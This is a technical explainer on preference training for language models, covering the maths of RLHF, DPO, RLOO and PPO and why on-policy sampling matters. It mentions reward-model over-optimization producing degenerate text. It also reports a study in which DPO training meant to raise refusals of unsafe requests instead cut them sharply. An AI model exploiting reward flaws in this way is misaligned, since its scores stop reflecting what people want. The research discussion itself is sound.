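# Exploration and exploitation when language models are trained on preferences, and why online sampling matters

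## How models are trained on preferences, and what there is to explore

After a language model has learned to predict text, people or other AI models compare its answers, and preference training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned the text predictor GPT-3 into the assistant-like InstructGPT. Some newer forms don't use reinforcement learning. All forms rely on judgements of a tiny fraction of the answers the model could give, so the choice of which answers to sample, and which of those to send to a judge, limits what training can improve.

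### From comparisons to scores

A prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and a response, y, is the text a language model returns. The model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning is much simpler here than in robotics or games, because the whole response counts as one action, earns one score, and usually doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

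The data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the judge preferred. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried marks out of ten but gave them up because two good labelers would use the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are easier to make, though still noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers choosing the better of two summaries agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

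The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such noisy choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so judges should pick the first response about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises that to 95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Only the difference matters. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons can never settle the absolute level of reward for a prompt.

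A reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices probable by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the pairs, where r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l is the score of the other. If two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler preferred the higher-scoring one and 1.31 when the labeler preferred the other. This formula doesn't account for all human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

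### Reward, and the price of moving away

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to look for the policy with the highest average reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when π often produces responses that π_ref rarely would. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

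The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model has learned from responses close to those of π_ref, and its scores become unreliable for responses further away (over-optimization, covered below). Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for cheerful prose without the penalty and got strings of "easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues give a second reason, that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore and keeps it from collapsing onto a single answer. This is only partly true, because the penalty favours the kind of variety π_ref already has and falls most heavily on the responses that are least likely under π_ref.

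The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 2. The table gives the probability of B under the best policy, first when π_ref produces B one time in ten and then when it does so one time in a million.

| β | B, if π_ref gives it 10% | B, if π_ref gives it 0.0001% |
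|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 85.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

A large β leaves the model nearly where it started, and a small one lets a modest advantage in reward overturn long odds. The small values are not fanciful: Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarization tasks, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. (A response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero for every β.)

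The bottom right-hand cell shows why exploration is needed. The best policy gives B almost every time, but sampling from π_ref would take a million draws, on average, to produce B once. The formula describes the best policy but doesn't show how to reach it. The policy can't simply be computed either, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. In Ziegler and colleagues' shortest task, continuing a story by 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, there were about 10^113 possible responses, and they trained on two million samples.

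### Exploration and exploitation

The standard example is the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays a dollar on half its plays and machine B on 70% of them, but the gambler does not know this. Suppose the gambler tries each once, and A pays while B does not, which happens 15% of the time. If the gambler then always picks the machine with the better average so far, they will play A forever, because A's average will stay above zero and B's will stay at zero unless B is played again. They will lose an average of 20 cents a play compared with playing B. Playing the machine that looks best is called exploitation, and playing another to learn more about it is called exploration. Exploration wastes money whenever the other machine really is worse.

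A prompt with its possible responses is a bandit of this kind, with one machine for each response. There are far too many responses to try them all, but nearly all of the 10^113 strings are gibberish, and a pretrained model already gives them almost no probability. It may also give very little probability to good but unusual answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the difficulty by coverage, using the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under π_ref. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from π_ref to get a high reward by chance. It is about a million in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

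The other obstacle is that paying people to judge everything a model writes in training would cost too much. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses but had at most 60,000 human labels. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, while their policy wrote a million summaries and received a score for each. About 80 contractors, paid by the hour, made the comparisons, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*.

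Most methods explore passively, which means they sample from the policy and rely on its randomness to occasionally produce something new. Deliberate exploration changes the objective, or how responses are chosen, so that uncertain or rare responses come up more often. Foster and colleagues classify both online DPO (described below) and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the original recipe, as passive, because neither has a mechanism that promotes novelty.

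### Two searches under one name

The word "exploration" refers to two different searches in this literature. The first is for responses that a fixed reward model scores highly. The reward model can score as many candidates as the available computation allows. The second is for responses whose labels would provide new information about what people prefer. Each attempt in this search uses up a label, and a response can be worth labelling even if nobody expects it to be good.

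Suppose an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a slightly different sample of the same comparisons, gives response C scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and response D scores of −1, 1 and 3. C is the better choice for getting a high score, but if only one more human label can be collected, it should probably be for D, where the models disagree and the label would show which of them is more accurate. Christiano and colleagues did roughly this in 2017, sending people the pairs on which their ensemble's predictions varied most. They called it a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse. More recently, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines exploration as deciding which comparisons to query so as to reduce uncertainty about the reward, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) picks responses by a measure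 of information gain, using a network designed to estimate the uncertainty in its reward estimates.

The two searches also use different resources. Foster and colleagues count an algorithm's requests for feedback separately from the responses it samples. In the simplified class of policies they study, deliberate exploration can keep the number of requests small even when coverage is poor, but no algorithm in their framework can do the same for the number of samples.

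Success in the first search does not help with the second. If the reward model is wrong about D, using it to score ten million more samples will not correct the error.

### Who generates the responses, and whether new labels arrive

Training methods differ in whether the responses come from a fixed dataset or the current policy, and in whether new labels are collected during training.

| Method | Source of the responses | New labels during training? |
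|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed dataset | no |
| RLOO with a frozen reward model | current policy | no, only scores from the reward model |
| Online DPO | current policy | yes |
| Batched collection, as in Stiennon and colleagues | current policy, older policies and human writers | yes, between rounds |

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs usually form a fixed batch, often a public dataset.

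*Back to Basics* (2024) argued for REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) as a simpler replacement for PPO. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and compares each response's score with the average score of the others. The protocol in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) takes the reward model's parameters as an input and never updates them. A run of this kind generates new responses throughout but gains no new information about what people like.

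Online DPO, as Foster and colleagues describe it, draws two responses from the current policy in each round, obtains feedback on them, adds them to the dataset and refits the policy. The feedback can come from a person or a program. If it comes from a frozen reward model, online DPO belongs with RLOO in the second row of the table.

Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to mean collecting new labels during training. Stiennon and colleagues called their procedure "offline", although they repeatedly collected new batches of comparisons and retrained on them. A recent survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe where the responses come from. It uses "online" and "offline" as the wider reinforcement-learning literature does, to describe whether interaction continues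 or the dataset is fixed. Training can include on-policy sampling (or online sampling), where the current policy generates the training responses, without fresh feedback, where new preference labels come in during training, and vice versa.

### How the recipe arose, and what became of it

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, began with simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, which covered less than 1% of what it did. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored the rest. People kept comparing new clips throughout training, which the researchers found stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

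Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, with a version of GPT-2 and the KL penalty. They also tried collecting labels during training. This seemed to help with summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on labels gathered beforehand 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its results table. It made no difference for the simpler task of writing in a given style. It was also difficult to run, because a bug in any component broke the whole training process and a careless labeler's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so the following year.

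Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the recipe its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and used PPO to raise that model's scores on 31,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. The second and third steps can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, but most of the comparisons came from the supervised models. The recipe that others copied therefore sampled on-policy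 during PPO, while its reward model relied mainly on labels for an earlier model's responses.

By late 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as those in mathematics. Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step into one that can take more compute than pretraining. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 5% as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, used more than 170% as many, and its training sampled over 100 million responses. Several developers now train a set of specialist models and combine them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates responses and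 the specialists provide the training signal.

On-policy sampling has become routine, at least at the largest scale, but much of it is used to train models on rewards that a program can verify. When that check is quick and exact, training only needs to search for high-scoring answers. For qualities that no program can verify, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, the search for informative labels also matters.

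## What DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Training also changes the probabilities of other responses, because probabilities must add up to one and a neural network can't adjust one response in isolation, but the loss doesn't control how they change. In one experiment, models trained with DPO to refuse dangerous requests refused far fewer of them than before.

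### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the best policy for a given reward r, the formula in the previous section:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Read this way, the formula defines a reward in terms of a policy. The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward, r̂. It is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less likely. With β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely as under the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.23.

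The second term contains Z(x), which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. Computing it takes four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, all for responses already in the dataset.

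The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The middle factor is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy starts out identical to the reference, and falls to 0.05 once the winner's implicit reward is 3 higher than the loser's. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could make the language model degenerate. The β in front scales the step, but β also appears in the implicit rewards, where it sets how far the policy must move before the middle factor shrinks. For a reward gap of 3, the difference between the log-ratios must change by 3 when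 β is 1 and by 30 when β is 0.1.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The dataset contains only one comparison, in which A is preferred to B, and β is 1. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

Now suppose a policy gives A a probability of 0.03, B 0.0003 and C 0.9697. The log-ratio of A is log 0.1 = −2.303, and that of B is log 0.001 = −6.908. The difference is 4.605, σ(4.605) is 0.990, and the loss is about 0.010. By the measure DPO uses, this policy has learned the comparison almost perfectly. But A, the preferred response, is now a tenth as likely as before, and C, which nobody judged, has about 97% of the probability.

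Other policies reach the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss | Implicit reward of C minus that of A | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| C takes over | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.9697 | 0.010 | 3.19 | 0.79 |
| C unchanged | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.010 | −0.68 | 0.38 |
| A takes over | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.010 | −2.58 | 0.82 |

In the last three rows, A is about a hundred times as likely as B, and the loss here depends only on that ratio. Each of these policies is optimal for some reward function. They differ in the reward they imply for C, and the dataset contains no information about C. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified because a line of solutions achieves zero loss, including one where the winner and the loser both have a probability close to zero.

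Adding the same constant to the reward of every response is harmless because it doesn't change the best policy. But adding a constant only to the rewards of A and B changes the policy a great deal without changing the loss.

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the dataset. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only those responses. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the best policies for that objective give each response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

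A large β does not help in the long run either. Most pairs have a single label, which looks like a preference that holds 100% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model can match that only with an infinite difference in reward. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. They show that a policy then minimises the loss if the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners' stay above zero, even if nearly all the probability lies on responses that appear nowhere in the data. In their analysis, β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not whether it can end there.

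Training won't necessarily pick the bad solution. If each response in the example had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's alone. It would reach a loss of 0.010 with sensible probabilities of about 0.87 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.12 for C. In a neural network, though, the responses share parameters, so an update computed from A and B also changes C's score.

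### Likelihood displacement in real models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when preferred responses become less probable on average during training even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more probable are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

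Each run of their smallest test used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After some supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on that prompt alone. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the biggest gains were in "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to as low as 0.44 but ended well above 0.65.

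The opposite answer can gain probability because of how a language model scores tokens. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that token's vector with an internal vector that represents the text so far. The DPO update pushes the internal vector in the direction of the winner's token vector minus the loser's. The subtraction cancels whatever the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

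For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the internal vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the CHES ranking of a public dataset. Winners lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the losses.

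In their main experiment, they used DPO to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe prompts more often. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them for training. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred; otherwise, a small reward model chose between the two. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one pass of DPO with β = 0.1, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so these falls were not the result of the usual tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

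The settings may partly explain the size of the effect. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still went down, which was fifty times the rate in their one-token tests. But the pairs were as close to the model's own distribution as a fixed dataset can be, because the model had just written them. The procedure did not sample new responses as training went on. Responses drawn halfway through training would probably have included some of the new harmful answers, and a judge could have marked them down.

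Later work has found the same fall in winners' probabilities in other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it for a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue. *ACPO* (2026) reports it for models that handle both images and text, where the winners' implicit reward rose briefly and then declined steadily. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments consistent with the shared-parameter explanation. One update on one pair raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, as intended. It hardly changed the probabilities of unrelated responses, but it also raised those of responses similar in meaning to the winner. With thousands of pairs, such side effects can add up or offset one another.

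Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries, using a small β of 0.01, and tracked the probability of individual winners. Of the winners that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The win rate was highest after the first pass, when the winners had already lost probability on average, so a drop in their probability does not by itself show that the model has got worse.

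### When the fall is harmless

A long response has a tiny probability, and it can lose most of that to paraphrases of itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses declined steadily, and inferred that probability was moving to responses unlike either. That may be right, but the measurement covers only those two exact strings, so it can't show whether the probability went to paraphrases or to nonsense. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it measured what the models wrote.

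Lowering the probability of the preferred response may also be the right thing to do. If the shorter of two long-winded answers wins every comparison, it is reasonable to infer that a still shorter answer would be better, and training should then shift probability to it from both answers in the pair. Taken too far, the same inference leads to an empty reply. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. The comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the winners and raised that of the best response. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with random rewards and no shared features, so that judging one gave no information about another. The average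 probability of the unseen responses rose again, although the comparisons gave no evidence that those responses were good.

Pushing the model away from losing responses may help it generalize. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the push towards winning responses, and finds that the push away from losers shapes the model's behavior outside the training distribution late in training. It suggests that this contributes to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in generalization. If so, a remedy that simply weakens the push away from losers would also reduce that advantage.

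### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues also ask how good the data must be for DPO to have any guarantee. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from π_ref, and they define two conditions.

- Global coverage: for every policy π under consideration, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for all prompts and responses.
- Partial coverage, which they call local KL-ball coverage: the same kind of bound, but only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is below some limit.

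C is the largest factor by which a response can be more common in a policy's output than in the data. If the policies under consideration include one that always gives the reference's rarest response, C is at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference. The story-continuation task from the previous section has about 10^113 possible responses. At least one of them must have a probability of about 10^−113 or less, so C would be at least about 10^113.

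Partial coverage leaves out policies far from the reference, so its constant is never larger than the one for full coverage. But the constant can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.01 to a response that has probability 10^−40 under π_ref, and otherwise copies π_ref. Its KL divergence from π_ref is only about 0.87, but the probability ratio for that response is 10^38. Partial coverage is therefore still a real assumption about the data, though a much weaker one than full coverage.

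Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose π_ref produces only the first two, each with probability 0.5, both have a true reward of 0, and β is 1. The best policy is then π_ref itself. Now take a policy whose implicit reward is −0.01 for each of the two, which is almost exactly right for every response that can appear in the data. This policy gives them a probability of only 0.495 each, and the remaining 0.01 goes to the third response. Because π_ref never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy is infinitely bad by the objective DPO is supposed to optimize.

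A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinity won't occur in practice. Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C·√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses from π_ref. This bound is too large to be useful when C is anywhere near 10^113.

For RLHF with a separate reward model, they prove a bound of the same form, but with the much smaller constant from partial coverage. The smaller constant is enough for two reasons. First, a reward model's scores are bounded, often because developers clip or normalise them, whereas an implicit reward can grow without limit. Second, RLHF estimates the KL penalty on responses that the current policy has just generated, so if the policy becomes more likely to produce C, C appears in the samples and the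 penalty applies to it. If all scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most 2R/β. This bound is loose (it is 100 when R = 5 and β = 0.1), but DPO has no equivalent.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that RLHF will judge C correctly, because the reward model has to extrapolate from the same comparisons. If it scored A 4.6 above B and C 3.2 above A, RLHF with β = 1 would produce the policy in the row "C takes over". Song and colleagues also leave open whether RLHF needs partial coverage or could work with less.

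### HyPO: sampling without new labels

Based on this theory, Song and colleagues proposed a fix called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It then samples responses from the current policy and estimates the KL divergence from the reference model by comparing the responses' probabilities under the two models. The update lowers the DPO loss plus λ times that divergence, with λ chosen by experiment. The new responses need no preference labels or reward model scores.

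The first experiment compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia model and three runs each. GPT-4 judged the summaries to determine the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

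The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its gain is less certain than the larger model's. A second experiment used general chat data to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's and the win rate is corrected for length, the original model won 26.0% of the time, the DPO version 28.4% and the HyPO version 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

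HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain everything online methods gain. They mention that a separate reward model may also generalize better. HyPO uses on-policy samples only for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference. In the three-response example, the penalty is lowest for the policy that leaves C unchanged, at 0.38. It is slightly lower for "C takes over", at 0.79, than for "A takes over", at 0.82, because it measures distance from the reference and not how good C is.

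### Do other remedies stop the drift?

Defenders of offline training can argue that the drift comes from particular datasets and settings, and that regularization, better pairs or an extra loss term will contain it. The evidence supports much of this argument.

Razin and colleagues tried two of these remedies on their refusal data. Adding a term that rewards a high likelihood for the winner, as supervised fine-tuning does, prevented the fall in refusal rates. Filtering the pairs worked better. When they kept the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose further. That left only about 18 of some 370 training pairs, and the problem returned when they kept more than 15%. They also trained on pairs that each had a refusal and a harmful answer, written by a variety of models and labelled by people. The winners then gained probability and refusal rates did not fall.

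*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a theoretical condition for such a gain: DPO raises the likelihood of a response in the dataset if the current model underestimates how often it beats the alternatives it was paired with. A comparison between two near-identical refusals gives the model little of this kind to learn. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that discarding such pairs also discards any information they contain. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each one raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and combines the successful directions into an update. Unlike DPO's loss, this check requires the winner's own probability to rise. An online version adds unlabelled samples to control the KL divergence, as HyPO does.

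Changing the regularizer can also help. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a function that strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls. Their method, SquaredPO, beat the original model 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of the time after one, two and four passes, while DPO fell to 34.7%. (Chi-squared preference optimization, covered in a later section, ended at 48.3%.) But 51% is barely better than the original model, and the preferred responses still lost some probability. DPO's 51.8% after one pass was the highest win rate in the comparison, though not by a statistically significant margin, so stopping DPO early worked about as well as the new loss on this dataset.

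Fisch and colleagues tried another form of regularization. They trained a reward model on the pairs and fitted the policy's implicit rewards to the reward model's finite scores. Some versions also penalized the policy for losing probability on responses the reference model tends to produce. This approach performed about as well as DPO on ordinary preference data, and clearly better on data they had biased to link length with preference.

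*DPO-Shift* (2025) analyses a modified loss and finds a trade-off between keeping the chosen response likely and widening its margin over the rejected one. A penalty or a likelihood term can keep probability from shifting to C, but if C is the best response, it also prevents the policy from learning this. With a fixed dataset, better pairs can include C only if someone sampled it before training began. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves, for a simplified class of policies, that collecting comparisons from the current policy improves coverage as training goes on. With large enough batches, each update moves the policy to a region where its own samples cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative.

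## How RLOO and other on-policy methods explore

On-policy methods train on responses sampled from the current policy. If an update accidentally makes a strange response more likely, that response soon appears among the samples and gets a score, and later updates can make it less likely again. A response that the policy never produces gets no score, however good it would have been. Both effects result from how a single training step works, and RLOO's step is the easiest to understand.

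### One RLOO step

For each prompt, RLOO samples k responses from the current policy and runs the reward model on each. It then subtracts from each score the mean score of the other k − 1 responses. The result is the response's advantage. With k = 4 and scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0, the arithmetic is:

| Response | Score | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
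| 2 | 0.2 | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

The model's parameters then move in the direction

(1/k) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of response i. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits updates of this kind into two parts. The gradient ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction that makes response i more likely, and the advantage sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Here the step makes response 1 more likely and responses 2 and 4 less likely. Response 3 scored exactly the mean of the others and contributes nothing, though the other terms can still change its probability.

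Subtracting the mean reduces noise. Without it, the step would raise the probability of responses 1, 2 and 3, and only the average over many steps would separate the good from the mediocre. *Long-MDR* (2026) explains that the subtraction adds no bias because the baseline for a response comes entirely from the other samples and is therefore independent of that response. Over responses drawn from the policy, ∇log π averages to zero, and multiplying it by an independent number doesn't change that. Because of the subtraction, the model learns only from score differences within a group of samples, so four equal scores give four advantages of zero and no update.

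### Where the KL penalty enters

*Back to Basics* subtracts the penalty from each score before computing the advantages:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Suppose β is 0.1 and response 1 has become a hundred times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the other three are as likely as before. The penalty on response 1 is 0.46, which cuts its score from 1.0 to 0.54. The four advantages become 0.34, −0.11, 0.15 and −0.38. Response 1 still gains, but less than half as strongly, and response 3 now gains as well. If a response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The penalty or bonus acts directly only on responses that the policy has sampled.

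Other versions keep the KL penalty out of the reward. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which applies RLOO to mathematics problems, adds the KL divergence and an entropy bonus to the loss as separate terms, each with a coefficient of 0.001. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) drops the KL term, on the grounds that it often has little effect on reasoning tasks or makes results worse. Dropping it is easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when a reward model estimates their quality.

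### What happens to the unjudged response

The policy in the previous section gave 97% of its probability to C, the response nobody had judged. In on-policy training, almost every sample from that policy would be C, so the reward model would score C immediately. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores A one point above C. The KL penalty lowers C's reward by a further 0.89 because C has become more likely than under the reference, and raises A's by 2.30 because A has become ten times less likely. In a group of three Cs and one A, the advantage of A is 4.19 and that of each C is −1.40, so the update strongly favors A over C.

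About 88% of groups of four contain only C and produce no update, so the correction depends on the other 12%. A larger group would help, and so would a baseline taken from past rewards, which could lower C's probability even when the group contains only C.

The correction also depends on the reward model scoring C accurately. If the reward model wrongly scored C about 3.2 points above A, as in the previous section, the policy would not change. A new human label for C could expose the error, but RLOO with a frozen reward model never collects one.

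### How REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO differ

RLOO is a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that weights each log-probability gradient by a reward minus a baseline. Basic REINFORCE needs only one sample per prompt and can use the running average of all past rewards as its baseline. That average doesn't account for how hard the current prompt is, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can earn a reward above the baseline and be reinforced.

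Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually treats each token as a separate action and trains a second large network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partial response. It also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. To keep the policy close to the one that wrote the samples, PPO clips the update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%, the batch no longer moves it further in that direction. This limit affects exploration because it is relative. A token at 50% can rise to about 60% on one batch, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a variant called DAPO raises the upper limit for this reason. If each batch is used for only one update, clipping never takes effect. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026)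 notes that a PPO-style method with leave-one-out advantages is then identical to RLOO.

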